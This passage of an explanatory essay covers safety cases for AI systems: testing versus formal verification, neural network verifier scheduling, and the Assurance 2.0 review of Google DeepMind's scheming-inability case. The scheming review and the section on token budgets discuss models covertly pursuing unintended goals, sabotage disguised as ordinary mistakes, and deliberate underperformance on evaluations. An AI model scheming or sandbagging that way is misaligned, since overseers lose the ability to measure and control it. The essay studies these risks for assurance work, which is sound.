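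How much the second argument adds depends on what it has in common with the first. Littlewood and Wright studied this with a model of a system whose failure rate is supposed to be below 1 in 1,000. The system passes 4,602 tests, and engineers prove that it meets its specification. But the specification may be wrong, and so may the judge that decides whether each test passed. Littlewood and Wright assume that any system satisfies a wrong specification and that a wrong judge never reports a failure.

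In one example, the proof alone leaves a 12 per cent doubt about the claim, and so do the tests alone. Together they leave 4.5 per cent. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give only 1.4 per cent.

Another example shows the effect of a mistake shared by the specification and the judge. The specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and the number of tests and the quality of the proof are held fixed. If the judge is always right when the specification is wrong, the tests can catch what the proof missed, and the remaining doubt is 0.022 per cent. If the judge is always wrong in those cases, the doubt is 9.8 per cent, about 450 times as much.

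At the hospital, the same pharmacist might write the maximum doses into the specification and then judge the test results. If she believes a drug's safe maximum is ten times its real value, the proof will succeed and the tests will pass. A second pharmacist could judge the tests from a different reference book. This would use no GPU-hours and could strengthen the safety case more than thousands of extra tests.

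Adding a successful proof can reduce confidence. In Littlewood and Wright's example, passed tests alone give 99.96 per cent confidence in the claim, and adding the proof lowers this to 96.7 per cent. The assessor starts out almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the system is perfect. The proof is therefore very unlikely to succeed if the specification is right, but it will always succeed if the specification is wrong. When the proof succeeds, the assessor's doubt about the specification rises from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent.

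Littlewood and Wright say that some of the numbers in this example may not match what real experts believe. But the reasoning applies to any surprisingly easy proof. If the first attempt to verify the hospital's form program succeeds within minutes, an engineer should check that the specification rules out some obviously harmful orders before relying on the result.

### How the price of proof changes the split

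Verification burden, a proposed measure, is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it and giving it basic tests. For seL4, a small operating-system core with a well-known correctness proof, writing the code took about 4 person-years and the proofs took about 20, so the burden was about 5. When an AI agent does both jobs, a developer can measure the burden more precisely by counting the tokens used for each.

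Suppose an AI agent uses 20 GPU-hours to write the hospital's form program. At seL4's burden, the proof would take 100 GPU-hours, well below the 670 available. It would still fit the budget at a burden of up to about 33. The burden probably varies widely between kinds of program, so the hospital should look for figures from similar software before relying on this estimate.

The hospital does not have to buy the whole proof at once. It can price each part and compare it with the testing it saves:

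| Part of the proof | Requests covered | Price in GPU-hours | Testing saved in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms for adults | 70% | 200 | 2,097 |
| Forms for children, with doses based on weight | 20% | 400 | 599 |
| Emails that follow a fixed template | 5% | 250 | 150 |

With these compute requirements, the first two parts are worth proving, but the third is not. The hospital would use 600 GPU-hours for proof and 330 for tests, including those that guard against a flawed proof. If the requirements halved, proving the third part would take 125 GPU-hours and become worthwhile. The proofs would then take 425 GPU-hours in total and the tests about 180, leaving nearly 400 unused. If the requirements doubled, no combination would fit the budget, and the hospital would have to accept a weaker claim or find more compute.

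AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the burden may fall. The hospital would still have to define what counts as a harmful order, and a pharmacist would have to review that definition even if an AI system drafted it.

The form program will also change, and each update may break the proof, just as it weakens the old test results. Rerunning the checker takes little effort, and if the proof no longer works, an agent may be able to repair the affected steps without starting again. A hospital that expects frequent updates should count these repairs as part of the work of the proof and compare them with the work of repeating the tests.

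Proofs that take less compute will not help much with the language model, since nobody can write a full specification for it, but faster tests would. If a test of the whole system took 12 seconds instead of 36, all 299,572 tests would just fit into the 1,000 GPU-hours. The hospital could then support its claim without a proof, although proving the first two parts, with the compute listed in the table, would still save it about 300 GPU-hours.

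## When to abandon a check and which to run next

A verifier may settle one query, meaning one property of one network, in a fraction of a second and then spend ten minutes on the next without settling it. A developer can get more proofs from the same compute if the verifier tries its methods in a sensible order and stops early on hopeless queries.

### The order of methods inside a verifier

Leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN first search for a counterexample. If they find none, they calculate a sound bound that takes little compute, then a tighter one. They split the problem into parts only if neither bound settles the query.

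Suppose the hospital has 1,000 queries about its small network, one per medicine, to check whether the network flags every quantity of that medicine above ten times the ward's monthly average. The times and verdicts in the table are invented for illustration.

| Method | Time per query | Queries that reach it | Verdicts | Total time | Verdicts per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a counterexample | 0.1 s | 1,000 | 30 refuted | 1.7 min | 18 |
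| Cheap bound | 0.2 s | 970 | 600 proved | 3.2 min | 186 |
| Tighter bound | 5 s | 370 | 200 proved | 31 min | 6.5 |
| Splitting | 60 s on average, or 600 s for a timeout | 170 | 100 proved, 10 refuted | 11.8 h | 0.15 |

The first three methods decide 830 queries in 36 minutes, which leaves only 170 for the expensive one.

The best order depends on each method's cost c and its chance p of deciding a query. If method A runs first and B runs only when A fails, the average cost is

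c_A + (1 − p_A) c_B

Comparing this with the cost of the reverse order shows that A should go first if

p_A / c_A > p_B / c_B

By this rule, the hospital should calculate the quick bound before searching for counterexamples, because most of its properties are true. The swap would save less than a minute. The search is more useful when many properties are false, since a sound bound can never prove a false property.

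Verdicts also differ in value. A proof about a painkiller that the ward orders every day adds more to the safety claim than one about a drug it orders twice a year. The general rule is to choose the step with the highest

(chance of a verdict × gain in the safety claim) / compute

A similar comparison can decide between tightening a bound and splitting. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, point out that both bring smaller and smaller improvements. Their verifier keeps a running average of how much each split raises the lower bound. It switches to a slower, tighter bounding method when

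gain from tightening × (time of current method / time of slower method) > recent gain per split

If the slower method takes twice as long and raises the bound by 0.06, its adjusted gain is 0.03. The verifier therefore switches once splits raise the bound by less than 0.03.

Further tightening can soon stop being worthwhile. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), a setting that allowed more rounds of tightening verified 301 queries instead of 298 but took 37 per cent longer. The added time per extra query verified was about 37 times the average time per query.

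A fixed time limit breaks the rule because it gives every query the same maximum, whether the search is nearly finished or has made no progress for nine minutes. In the hospital's example, the 60 queries that time out use ten GPU-hours, about 80 per cent of the total and enough to run 1,000 tests of the whole system.

Raising the time limit seldom lets a verifier finish the hardest queries. According to *Solution aware vs global ReLU selection*, the number of parts can double with each neuron split, but the number a verifier can process grows only in proportion to the time. Going from ten minutes to twenty may therefore let it split only one more neuron.

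### Predicting a timeout

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained classifiers to recognise hopeless queries while the verifier is still running. They ran three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, on up to 11 sets of queries about image classifiers, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. Queries that timed out often used most of the compute. On the Marabou set, α,β-CROWN decided 193 of 500 queries, and the 307 that timed out used 51.2 of the 51.7 GPU-hours.

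Some of the classifiers' features are fixed before splitting starts, including the initial bounds, the number of undecided neurons, the gap between the network's two highest scores, and how close the search for a counterexample came to succeeding. Others change as the verifier works, such as the number of parts it has created, the share it has proved, the depth of the splits, the current bounds, and the time the latest batch took on the GPU. The features that track splitting progress were the most informative, while the initial bounds helped mainly early on.

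Every 10 seconds, a classifier estimates whether the query will time out. Each checkpoint has its own classifier, a random forest that combines the predictions of 200 decision trees. If the classifier's confidence in a timeout is above 0.99, the verifier stops and returns "unknown". Otherwise it runs for another 10 seconds. A wrong prediction can stop the verifier before it would have reached a verdict, but it can't produce a false proof.

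Running time fell by 64 per cent on average. Among queries still running after 10 seconds, the classifiers correctly stopped 84 per cent of those that would have timed out and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of the solvable ones. The share of all solvable queries wrongly stopped was much smaller, because many finish within 10 seconds. Over all 27 combinations of verifier and query set, the method lost 41 of 13,348 verdicts and cut total compute from 1,072 GPU-hours to 242.

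Kaulen and colleagues also tried lower confidence thresholds. The table shows totals of their results for α,β-CROWN, and its last column compares each row with the one above.

| Confidence required to stop | GPU-hours | Verdicts lost, out of 5,785 | Extra compute per verdict regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 160 | – |
| 0.9 | 49 | 41 | 7 minutes |
| 0.99 | 71 | 17 | 56 minutes |
| Never stop early | 326 | 0 | 15 hours |

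The last 17 verdicts took 15 GPU-hours each. The hospital could run 1,500 tests of its whole system in that time, so it should run a check this long only when the verdict matters a great deal to its claim.

The method did worse on some query sets:

| Verifier and query set | Timeouts caught | Solvable queries wrongly stopped | Running time used | Verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Tiny ImageNet | 99% | 0% | 31% | 0 of 421 |
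| VeriNet, Marabou | 95% | 53% | 12% | 8 of 176 |
| α,β-CROWN, Conv Small | 100% | 20% | 80% | 10 of 979 |
| α,β-CROWN, Conv Big | 43% | 0% | 68% | 0 of 918 |
| Oval, Conv Small | 9% | 0% | 100% | 0 of 958 |

Kaulen and colleagues attribute the weak results to a shortage of examples. α,β-CROWN timed out on only one of the 980 queries in Conv Small and 11 of the 929 in Conv Big, so the classifiers had very few timeouts to learn from. In Marabou, they had too few slow successes, because the verifiers solved most queries quickly or not at all, and solved only 11 to 15 after the first 10 seconds. VeriNet's error rate of 53 per cent therefore comes from just eight queries.

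The savings come from a simulation on recorded runs. Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each verifier and query set, using four-fifths of the queries. The savings do not count the full-length runs that supplied the training data. A hospital with 1,000 queries of a new kind would first need full-length runs on many of them to train a classifier. The method is better suited to a developer who has thousands of similar queries or repeats them after every update.

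*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) concludes that timeouts are predictable but that precise running times seem impossible to predict for new queries. A developer therefore can't use a timeout prediction to decide how much compute to set aside for a query.

### Running more than one verifier

When one verifier fails, another may succeed. A portfolio runs several verifiers on the same query, in parallel or in turn, while algorithm selection picks one for each query in advance. *CHCVerif* (2025) reports that about a third of the entries in a 2025 software verification competition used one of these approaches.

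König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers. For the leading CPU-based tools, they calculated the effect of giving two verifiers 1,800 seconds each per query instead of giving one verifier 3,600. The table shows how many of 2,500 queries each option decided.

| Images | Best verifier alone | Its partner alone | Both, with half the time each |
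|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,799 (VeriNet) | 1,754 (nnenum) | 1,817 |
| CIFAR-10 | 915 (Neurify) | 841 (VeriNet) | 963 |

The portfolios decided 1 and 5 per cent more queries than the best single verifier with the same maximum compute.

A verifier with a low score can still be a useful addition. Neurify decided only 871 queries on the handwritten digits, but it beat VeriNet on the number of queries that no other CPU-based tool could decide. Many failures on the CIFAR-10 networks occurred because the tools could not handle the network's structure, so more time would not have helped. A short trial would reveal this before the hospital scheduled a long run.

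Running the methods in turn requires a rule for when to switch. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019) gives the example of CPAchecker, which won a 2013 software verification competition by running one method for up to 100 seconds and then switching to another. Choosing a method in advance can also help, even if the choice takes time. *Algorithm Selection for Software Verification using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a selector called Graves that spent 46 per cent of its time choosing a verifier. It still verified 9.3 per cent more problems than the best single verifier in the same total time.

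A parallel portfolio usually accepts the first answer, which is risky if one of the tools has a bug. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifiers had 900 seconds per problem. Nearly all the wrong verdicts came in the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread more evenly. A portfolio could therefore accept a wrong verdict before a slower tool found the right one. That makes it more important to replay counterexamples and to confirm key proofs with a second verifier.

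### Reusing a proof after an update

When a developer changes a network's weights, the old proof no longer applies, but it can speed up the new one. Reusing it this way is called incremental verification. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called IVAN that saves the tree of splits from the original proof. For the updated network, IVAN starts from the parts at the ends of that tree, removes splits that helped little, and favours splits that worked well before. It calculates new bounds for all the parts it uses, so the new proof does not rely on the old bounds.

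Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights had been rounded to 8 or 16 bits, which makes a network faster to run. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. In one case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43.

Reusing old splits can slow verification when the network has changed too much. When the researchers randomly changed every weight by 2 per cent, IVAN was still faster than a fresh start on all five image classifiers. With changes of 10 per cent, it was slower on four of the five. The hospital could reuse its splits after lightly retraining its small network. If the supplier sent a network with a different architecture, the hospital would have to start again, because each split refers to a particular neuron.

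Reuse also helps with a series of queries about an unchanged network. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of neuron states that the verifier has found impossible. These remain impossible in any narrower query, so the verifier can skip them. This made it up to 1.9 times as fast. If the hospital first checks all quantities above ten times the monthly average and then only those above fourteen times, it can reuse all the recorded combinations. It can't do so if it lowers the threshold to eight times, because some of them might be possible in the wider range.

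An abandoned query may be worth retrying after an update. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, reused earlier solutions when the network, the input or the size of the permitted disturbance changed. This saved time in most cases and solved some queries that had timed out when run from scratch.

### Counting abandoned queries

Abandoned queries tend to be the hard ones, such as queries about true properties that hold by a narrow margin or false properties whose counterexamples are difficult to find. Leaving these queries out of the results can therefore give a misleading picture of the network.

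Of the hospital's 1,000 queries, the verifier proved 900, refuted 40 and abandoned 60. The verified share is 90 per cent. The true share is also 90 per cent if all the abandoned properties are false, and 96 per cent if they are all true:

900/1,000 ≤ true share ≤ (900 + 60)/1,000

The hospital should report this range and all three counts. Dropping the abandoned queries from the denominator would give 900/940, or 95.7 per cent, almost the top of the range. That figure would be right only if the abandoned properties were true as often as the others. But in the second layer of GPT-2, at least 42 per cent of the cases that the zonotope-based method left undecided were real failures.

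Dropping abandoned queries also lets a developer raise its reported score by giving up sooner. If the hospital stopped its searches earlier and missed 20 of the 40 counterexamples, it would report 900/920, or 97.8 per cent, for the same network. With all 1,000 queries in the denominator, the verified share would stay at 90 per cent and the range would widen to 90–98 per cent.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) excludes timeouts from its robustness figures but reports that 1 to 5 per cent of queries timed out in the main results. Readers can use this rate to work out the range for the true robust share. If 5 per cent of queries timed out and 90 per cent of the rest were robust, between 85.5 and 90.5 per cent of all queries are robust.

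A verifier that is complete in theory can still time out, so timeouts need their own category. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) studies which inputs can change a network's decision. The standard approach counts an input as important if the verifier times out on it, although the input may have no effect. The paper's method separates inputs into those the verifier has proved irrelevant, those with a counterexample and those still unknown.

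The hospital could learn more about its 60 abandoned queries by choosing ten at random and running each for much longer. Choosing the ones that look easiest would bias the result again. But if the safety case includes a claim about every medicine, even one undecided query leaves that claim unproved. The hospital could instead limit the claim to the 900 medicines with proofs and send every order for the other 100 to a pharmacist.

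## Which claims in a safety case deserve the effort

The hospital's safety case depends on the failure rate for emails and notes, but someone also has to show that the gate enforces its rules, that the test requests resemble real requests from the ward, and that whoever judges the tests recognises a harmful order. More work on one of these claims achieves little if most of the doubt is about another.

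### Finding the claim that limits the case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through part of an argument about cyber misuse. The developer claims it can detect when its model enables a new kind of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The paper splits this claim into three subclaims and gives each an illustrative probability.

| Subclaim | Probability |
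|---|---|
| Monitoring detects any new kind of attack within one day. | 60% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection. | 90% |
| The model goes offline within one day of the safety case failing. | 80% |

If the subclaims are independent, all three are true with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43 per cent. Removing all doubt about the updates would raise this to only 48 per cent, and removing all doubt about the shutdown as well would raise it to 60 per cent. Removing all doubt about monitoring alone would raise it to 72 per cent, so the developer should work on monitoring first.

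To decide which defeaters to investigate first, the paper recommends considering how likely each doubt is to be justified, how it would affect the top claim, and how much effort it would take to settle. One simple way to combine these is

priority = chance that the doubt is justified × harm it would add / effort to settle it

The hospital might use it as follows, with figures invented for illustration.

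| Doubt | Chance it is justified | Extra harmful orders per 100,000 requests if it is | Staff hours to settle it | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request sent twice leads to two orders. | 30% | 2 | 6 | 0.100 |
| The ward gets more handwritten notes than the tests included. | 20% | 1.5 | 4 | 0.075 |
| The judge overlooks confusions between similar names. | 10% | 5 | 16 | 0.031 |
| The gate's dose check has a bug that the proof missed. | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

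A faulty dose check would do the most harm, but it ranks last because the proof has already removed nearly all the doubt about it. The table gives all harmful orders equal weight, so if one kind of mistake is more likely to kill, the hospital should weight it more heavily.

More tests on emails and notes would be a poor use of the budget now. Raising confidence in the failure rate on them from 95 to 99 per cent would take about 16,000 extra tests, or 161 GPU-hours. If the existing tests include too few handwritten notes, the extra tests will too. Counting a week's requests on the ward would take four staff hours and show whether that is the case.

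The top claim also depends on some subclaims more than others. If the gate's maximum dose already blocks most of the large orders that the hospital's small network should flag, a failure of the network would seldom reach a patient. Spending many GPU-hours to prove that the network flags those orders would then add little support to the top claim. If no practical check can settle a doubt, the hospital may do better to change the system. For example, it could make the gate refuse a second identical order within an hour instead of measuring how often nurses send duplicates.

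Rough figures are good enough for ranking doubts but not for calculating total confidence. The cyber argument has seven components, counting the justifications for its steps, and each would need about 99.3 per cent confidence to give 95 per cent overall. According to the paper, this arithmetic penalises thorough authors, because each extra claim lowers the total. In the hospital's table, the top and bottom priorities differ by a factor of 100, so a tenfold error would not reverse their order. The top two are close enough that the hospital could start with either.

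A ranking also omits doubts that nobody has written down. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards and assess their risks before building the argument, as safety engineers do.

### How the car and aircraft industries grade rigour

Established industries decide in advance how much checking each level of danger requires. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, rates each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). Exposure reflects how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. A controllability rating of 3 means that many drivers could not avoid the harm.

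Adding up the ratings gives the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. A fault that disables the brakes in normal traffic could score 3 + 4 + 3 and get level D. An equally deadly fault that matters only on icy roads might have an exposure of 2 and get level B. The standard recommends formal verification at levels C and D, but does not require it.

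DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, grades each program by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests have to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As for B, and each condition has to change a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As for C, and every outcome of every decision |
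| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No code coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No code coverage requirement |

The hospital's gate releases an order only if three conditions hold. Under the coverage rules, level B requires at least two tests of this decision, one that releases an order and one that refuses it. Level A requires four, one in which all three conditions hold and one for each condition failing alone. The higher levels also require more independence. Someone other than the developer has to verify 30 of the objectives at level A, compared with 5 at level C.

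DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. For example, a proof that a function meets its detailed requirements can replace the tests of that function. Airbus had already used proofs in this way for some of the software on its A380.

The developer still has to show that the method is sound, that each assumption is true, and that the analysis tool is reliable. If the proof is about the source code, the developer also has to show that the compiled program keeps the proved property. Proofs do not run the code, so they cannot provide the usual coverage figures. Instead, the developer has to show that the requirements are complete, that the analysis fully covers each one, and that the program contains no unintended code or data flows. Tests on the real hardware are still necessary because a proof about the code can miss problems such as a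 timing fault in the processor.

Under rules like these, the hospital could replace its tests of the gate's three conditions with a proof, but would still have to run the gate on the ward's computer. The coverage rules would be much less useful for the language model, because a single request can run almost every statement in the program that operates the model and still show very little about how the model handles other requests.

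*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that frontier AI has no standard that matches rigour to risk. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how much rigour is enough.

### Defeaters and residual doubts in Assurance 2.0

Without such a standard, a developer can still look for the weak points in its own argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step to be as close as possible to a deduction, in which the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. Suppose a hospital argues that its testing is sound because the judge is reliable, the procedure is correct and the tested software is the software in use. This argument is deductive only if the hospital adds the claim that nothing else could make the testing unsound. Stating that claim gives critics something specific to challenge. If the author cannot make a step deductive, they have to acknowledge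 the gap in the safety case.

Evidence has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure of how well it does so:

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if c is false. A weight near 1 means strong support, zero means none, and a negative weight counts against the claim.

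Suppose all 29,956 of the hospital's tests on emails and notes pass. There is a 37 per cent chance of this if the true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, and a 5 per cent chance if it is at the limit of 1 in 10,000. These two probabilities give a weight of 0.76. But if the judge never detects a harmful order, every test passes whatever the failure rate, so both probabilities are 1 and the weight is zero.

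Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating these figures. They think rating each probability low, medium or high is enough to reveal evidence that would look the same if the claim were false.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, and there are two kinds. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, for example because the judge was reliable only on an earlier version of the system. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a harmful order during a trial. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one.

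Some doubts will remain, and the author can accept one as residual after examining it, assessing its risk and recording the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. This criterion allows a decision under uncertainty, but the risk can still be hard to assess. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that developers often plan to handle new kinds of attack by monitoring for them after release. If the monitoring is in doubt, the developer has to assess the risk of attacks that nobody can yet describe.

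*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to report confidence as the number of defeaters resolved out of the total, such as 9 out of 10. This count is a poor substitute for weighing the defeaters, because the unresolved one could be the only doubt that matters.

### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two branches:

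- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances and can use that knowledge.
- Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities. If both are necessary, lacking either one is enough.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review that used Assurance 2.0. Six people, including Bloomfield, each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, a total of about four person-months.

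The published case included no criticality analysis, which would assess how dangerous a failure could be and how much rigour is needed as a result. The reviewers did their own, using the same three factors as the car industry. They rated severity at the highest level. Exposure was substantial but hard to determine, because "internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Controllability was uncertain, since scheming is by definition hard to detect. They wrote that a similar profile in cars or aircraft would require the most stringent assurance.

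The reviewers' most important objection concerns the first branch. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples to support this, and they offered counterexamples of accidents that required no stealth, only a change that got past ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

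Knight Capital is a weaker counterexample than CrowdStrike because its loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both cases were accidents, whereas most of Google DeepMind's text is about deliberate scheming. But the text's top claim was the broader one that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". CrowdStrike is a fair objection to that claim, and it also suggests that a saboteur might need only a change that looks like an ordinary mistake.

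Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, whether the model realises that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task. A thousand more runs of each would show more precisely how often the model notices the file, but not whether a model needs that ability to cause severe harm. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to claims about the tasks themselves, but only weak support to claims about what the model could do in deployment.

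Google DeepMind had itself noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, including that AI agents may act too fast for human overseers. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not quantify the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it as research, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. They praised the case's clarity and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field.

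Google DeepMind clarified what its top claim meant before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The review includes no reply from the company, which does not appear to have published one.

The reviewers noticed many of the main problems on first reading, and spent much of the project building the system model and risk analysis they lacked. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

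### Inability claims and token budgets

The second branch of Google DeepMind's argument is an inability claim, meaning a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. A failed attempt supports such a claim only if the tester gave the model a fair chance to succeed, which testers call elicitation. An AI agent uses tokens to reason, run commands and read the results, so a cap on tokens may stop it before it finishes.

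McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They raised the token limits, had the models summarise earlier work when their context filled up, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain compared with typical published budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) |
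|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. An old token limit may therefore understate a new model's ability more than it understated its predecessor's.

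The average gain on Humanity's Last Exam also depended on feedback. It was 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they did not. The higher figure may be the better guide to hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked. For a medical question with no way to check the answer, even the lower figure may overstate the gain, since one correct submission counted as success even if the model's later answers were wrong.

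Token budgets make a large difference to what models can do in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates how long a task, in human working time, the best models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is partly extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

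The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with how long the task would take a person. AISI puts it at thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A test capped at 2.5 million tokens therefore provides little evidence about attacks that would take an expert a week. But a larger budget doesn't help if the tasks are too easy. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest narrow tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so only harder tasks could reveal their limits.

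To judge whether a budget was large enough, a tester can look at whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The result is the number of percentage points the score would gain from ten times as many tokens if the trend continued. Suppose a model completes 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with 5 million tokens and 43 per cent with 10 million. Growth is then about 10 points, and the model's failures on the remaining tasks are weak evidence that it can't do them. McFadyen and colleagues treat remaining growth below 1 point as weak. On TerminalBench, all six models were still above that threshold at the cap.

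A curve can also be flat because of how the tester used the tokens. On HealthBench, longer runs hardly helped, but splitting the same total among ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one above-median answer from 50 to 78 per cent. On FrontierMath, splitting the tokens made little difference on average, and three of the newest models did worse. A tester who wants to claim that a model can't do a task should try both long runs and repeated attempts. If the model deliberately underperforms, both methods may still fail to show what it can do.

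A developer can't afford to run every test with the largest token budget. It makes sense to save that budget for the abilities that the case depends on most and whose misuse would do the most harm, and to state the budget in the claim, such as "fails all of these tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt". If token prices fall, an attack that costs too much for most criminals this year may be affordable next year, so a claim that depends on the cost needs an expiry date.

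## How much remaining uncertainty a regulator can accept

However the hospital divides its 1,000 GPU-hours, some doubt will remain about how often its agent makes harmful orders. Its regulator has to decide both what rate of harmful orders is tolerable and how sure it must be that the true rate is no higher. A limit such as 1 in 100,000 specifies only the tolerable rate, though people often treat it as a complete standard.

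### One limit at three levels of confidence

Suppose three regulators set the same limit of 1 in 100,000 but require different levels of confidence. Each approves a system only if it completes a fixed number of tests without a failure.

| Confidence required | Tests needed, all passed | GPU-hours | Chance of approving a system at twice the limit | Chance of approving a system at a tenth of the limit |
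|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69,315 | 693 | 25% | 93% |
| 95% | 299,572 | 2,996 | 0.25% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 690,773 | 6,908 | 0.0001% | 50% |

At 50 per cent confidence, a system that fails twice as often as the limit permits still has a one-in-four chance of approval. At 99.9 per cent, the regulator is extremely unlikely to approve such a system, but it also rejects half of the systems that are ten times safer than the limit requires. The hospital could meet the 50 per cent standard within its budget, but it would need almost seven times as much compute to meet the 99.9 per cent standard.

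The same results can also support several different claims. After 69,315 tests without a failure, the hospital can put the failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 50 per cent confidence, about 4 in 100,000 with 95 per cent, or 10 in 100,000 with 99.9 per cent. A developer who chooses the confidence level after seeing the results can therefore quote a limit ten times lower, by choosing 50 per cent instead of 99.9, without running another test.

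How much confidence a regulator should require depends partly on what happens if it refuses approval. Suppose the ward's staff currently make 5 harmful orders in 100,000 requests. If the agent passes 100,000 tests, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's rate is below 3 in 100,000. That doesn't meet the limit, but it is better than the staff's current rate, and a long delay for more testing could harm some patients. If the staff make only 0.5 harmful orders in 100,000, waiting does patients no harm.

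Statisticians can calculate how much confidence a set of tests supports, but they can't say how much is enough. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), decisions about which risks society should accept belong with the government, which answers to Parliament. Choosing between 95 and 99.9 per cent confidence is such a decision, because it determines how often people will use a dangerous system and how often they will go without a safe one.

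### Fixed numerical limits

Aviation regulators used past accident rates to set a limit of about one in a billion flight hours for each possible catastrophic failure. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. To do no worse, a new aircraft could have at most one accident caused by system failures in 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them.

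A fixed limit gives every manufacturer the same target, which engineers can divide among the parts of a system. It also protects the standard from commercial pressure, because nobody can relax it for a project that is running late.

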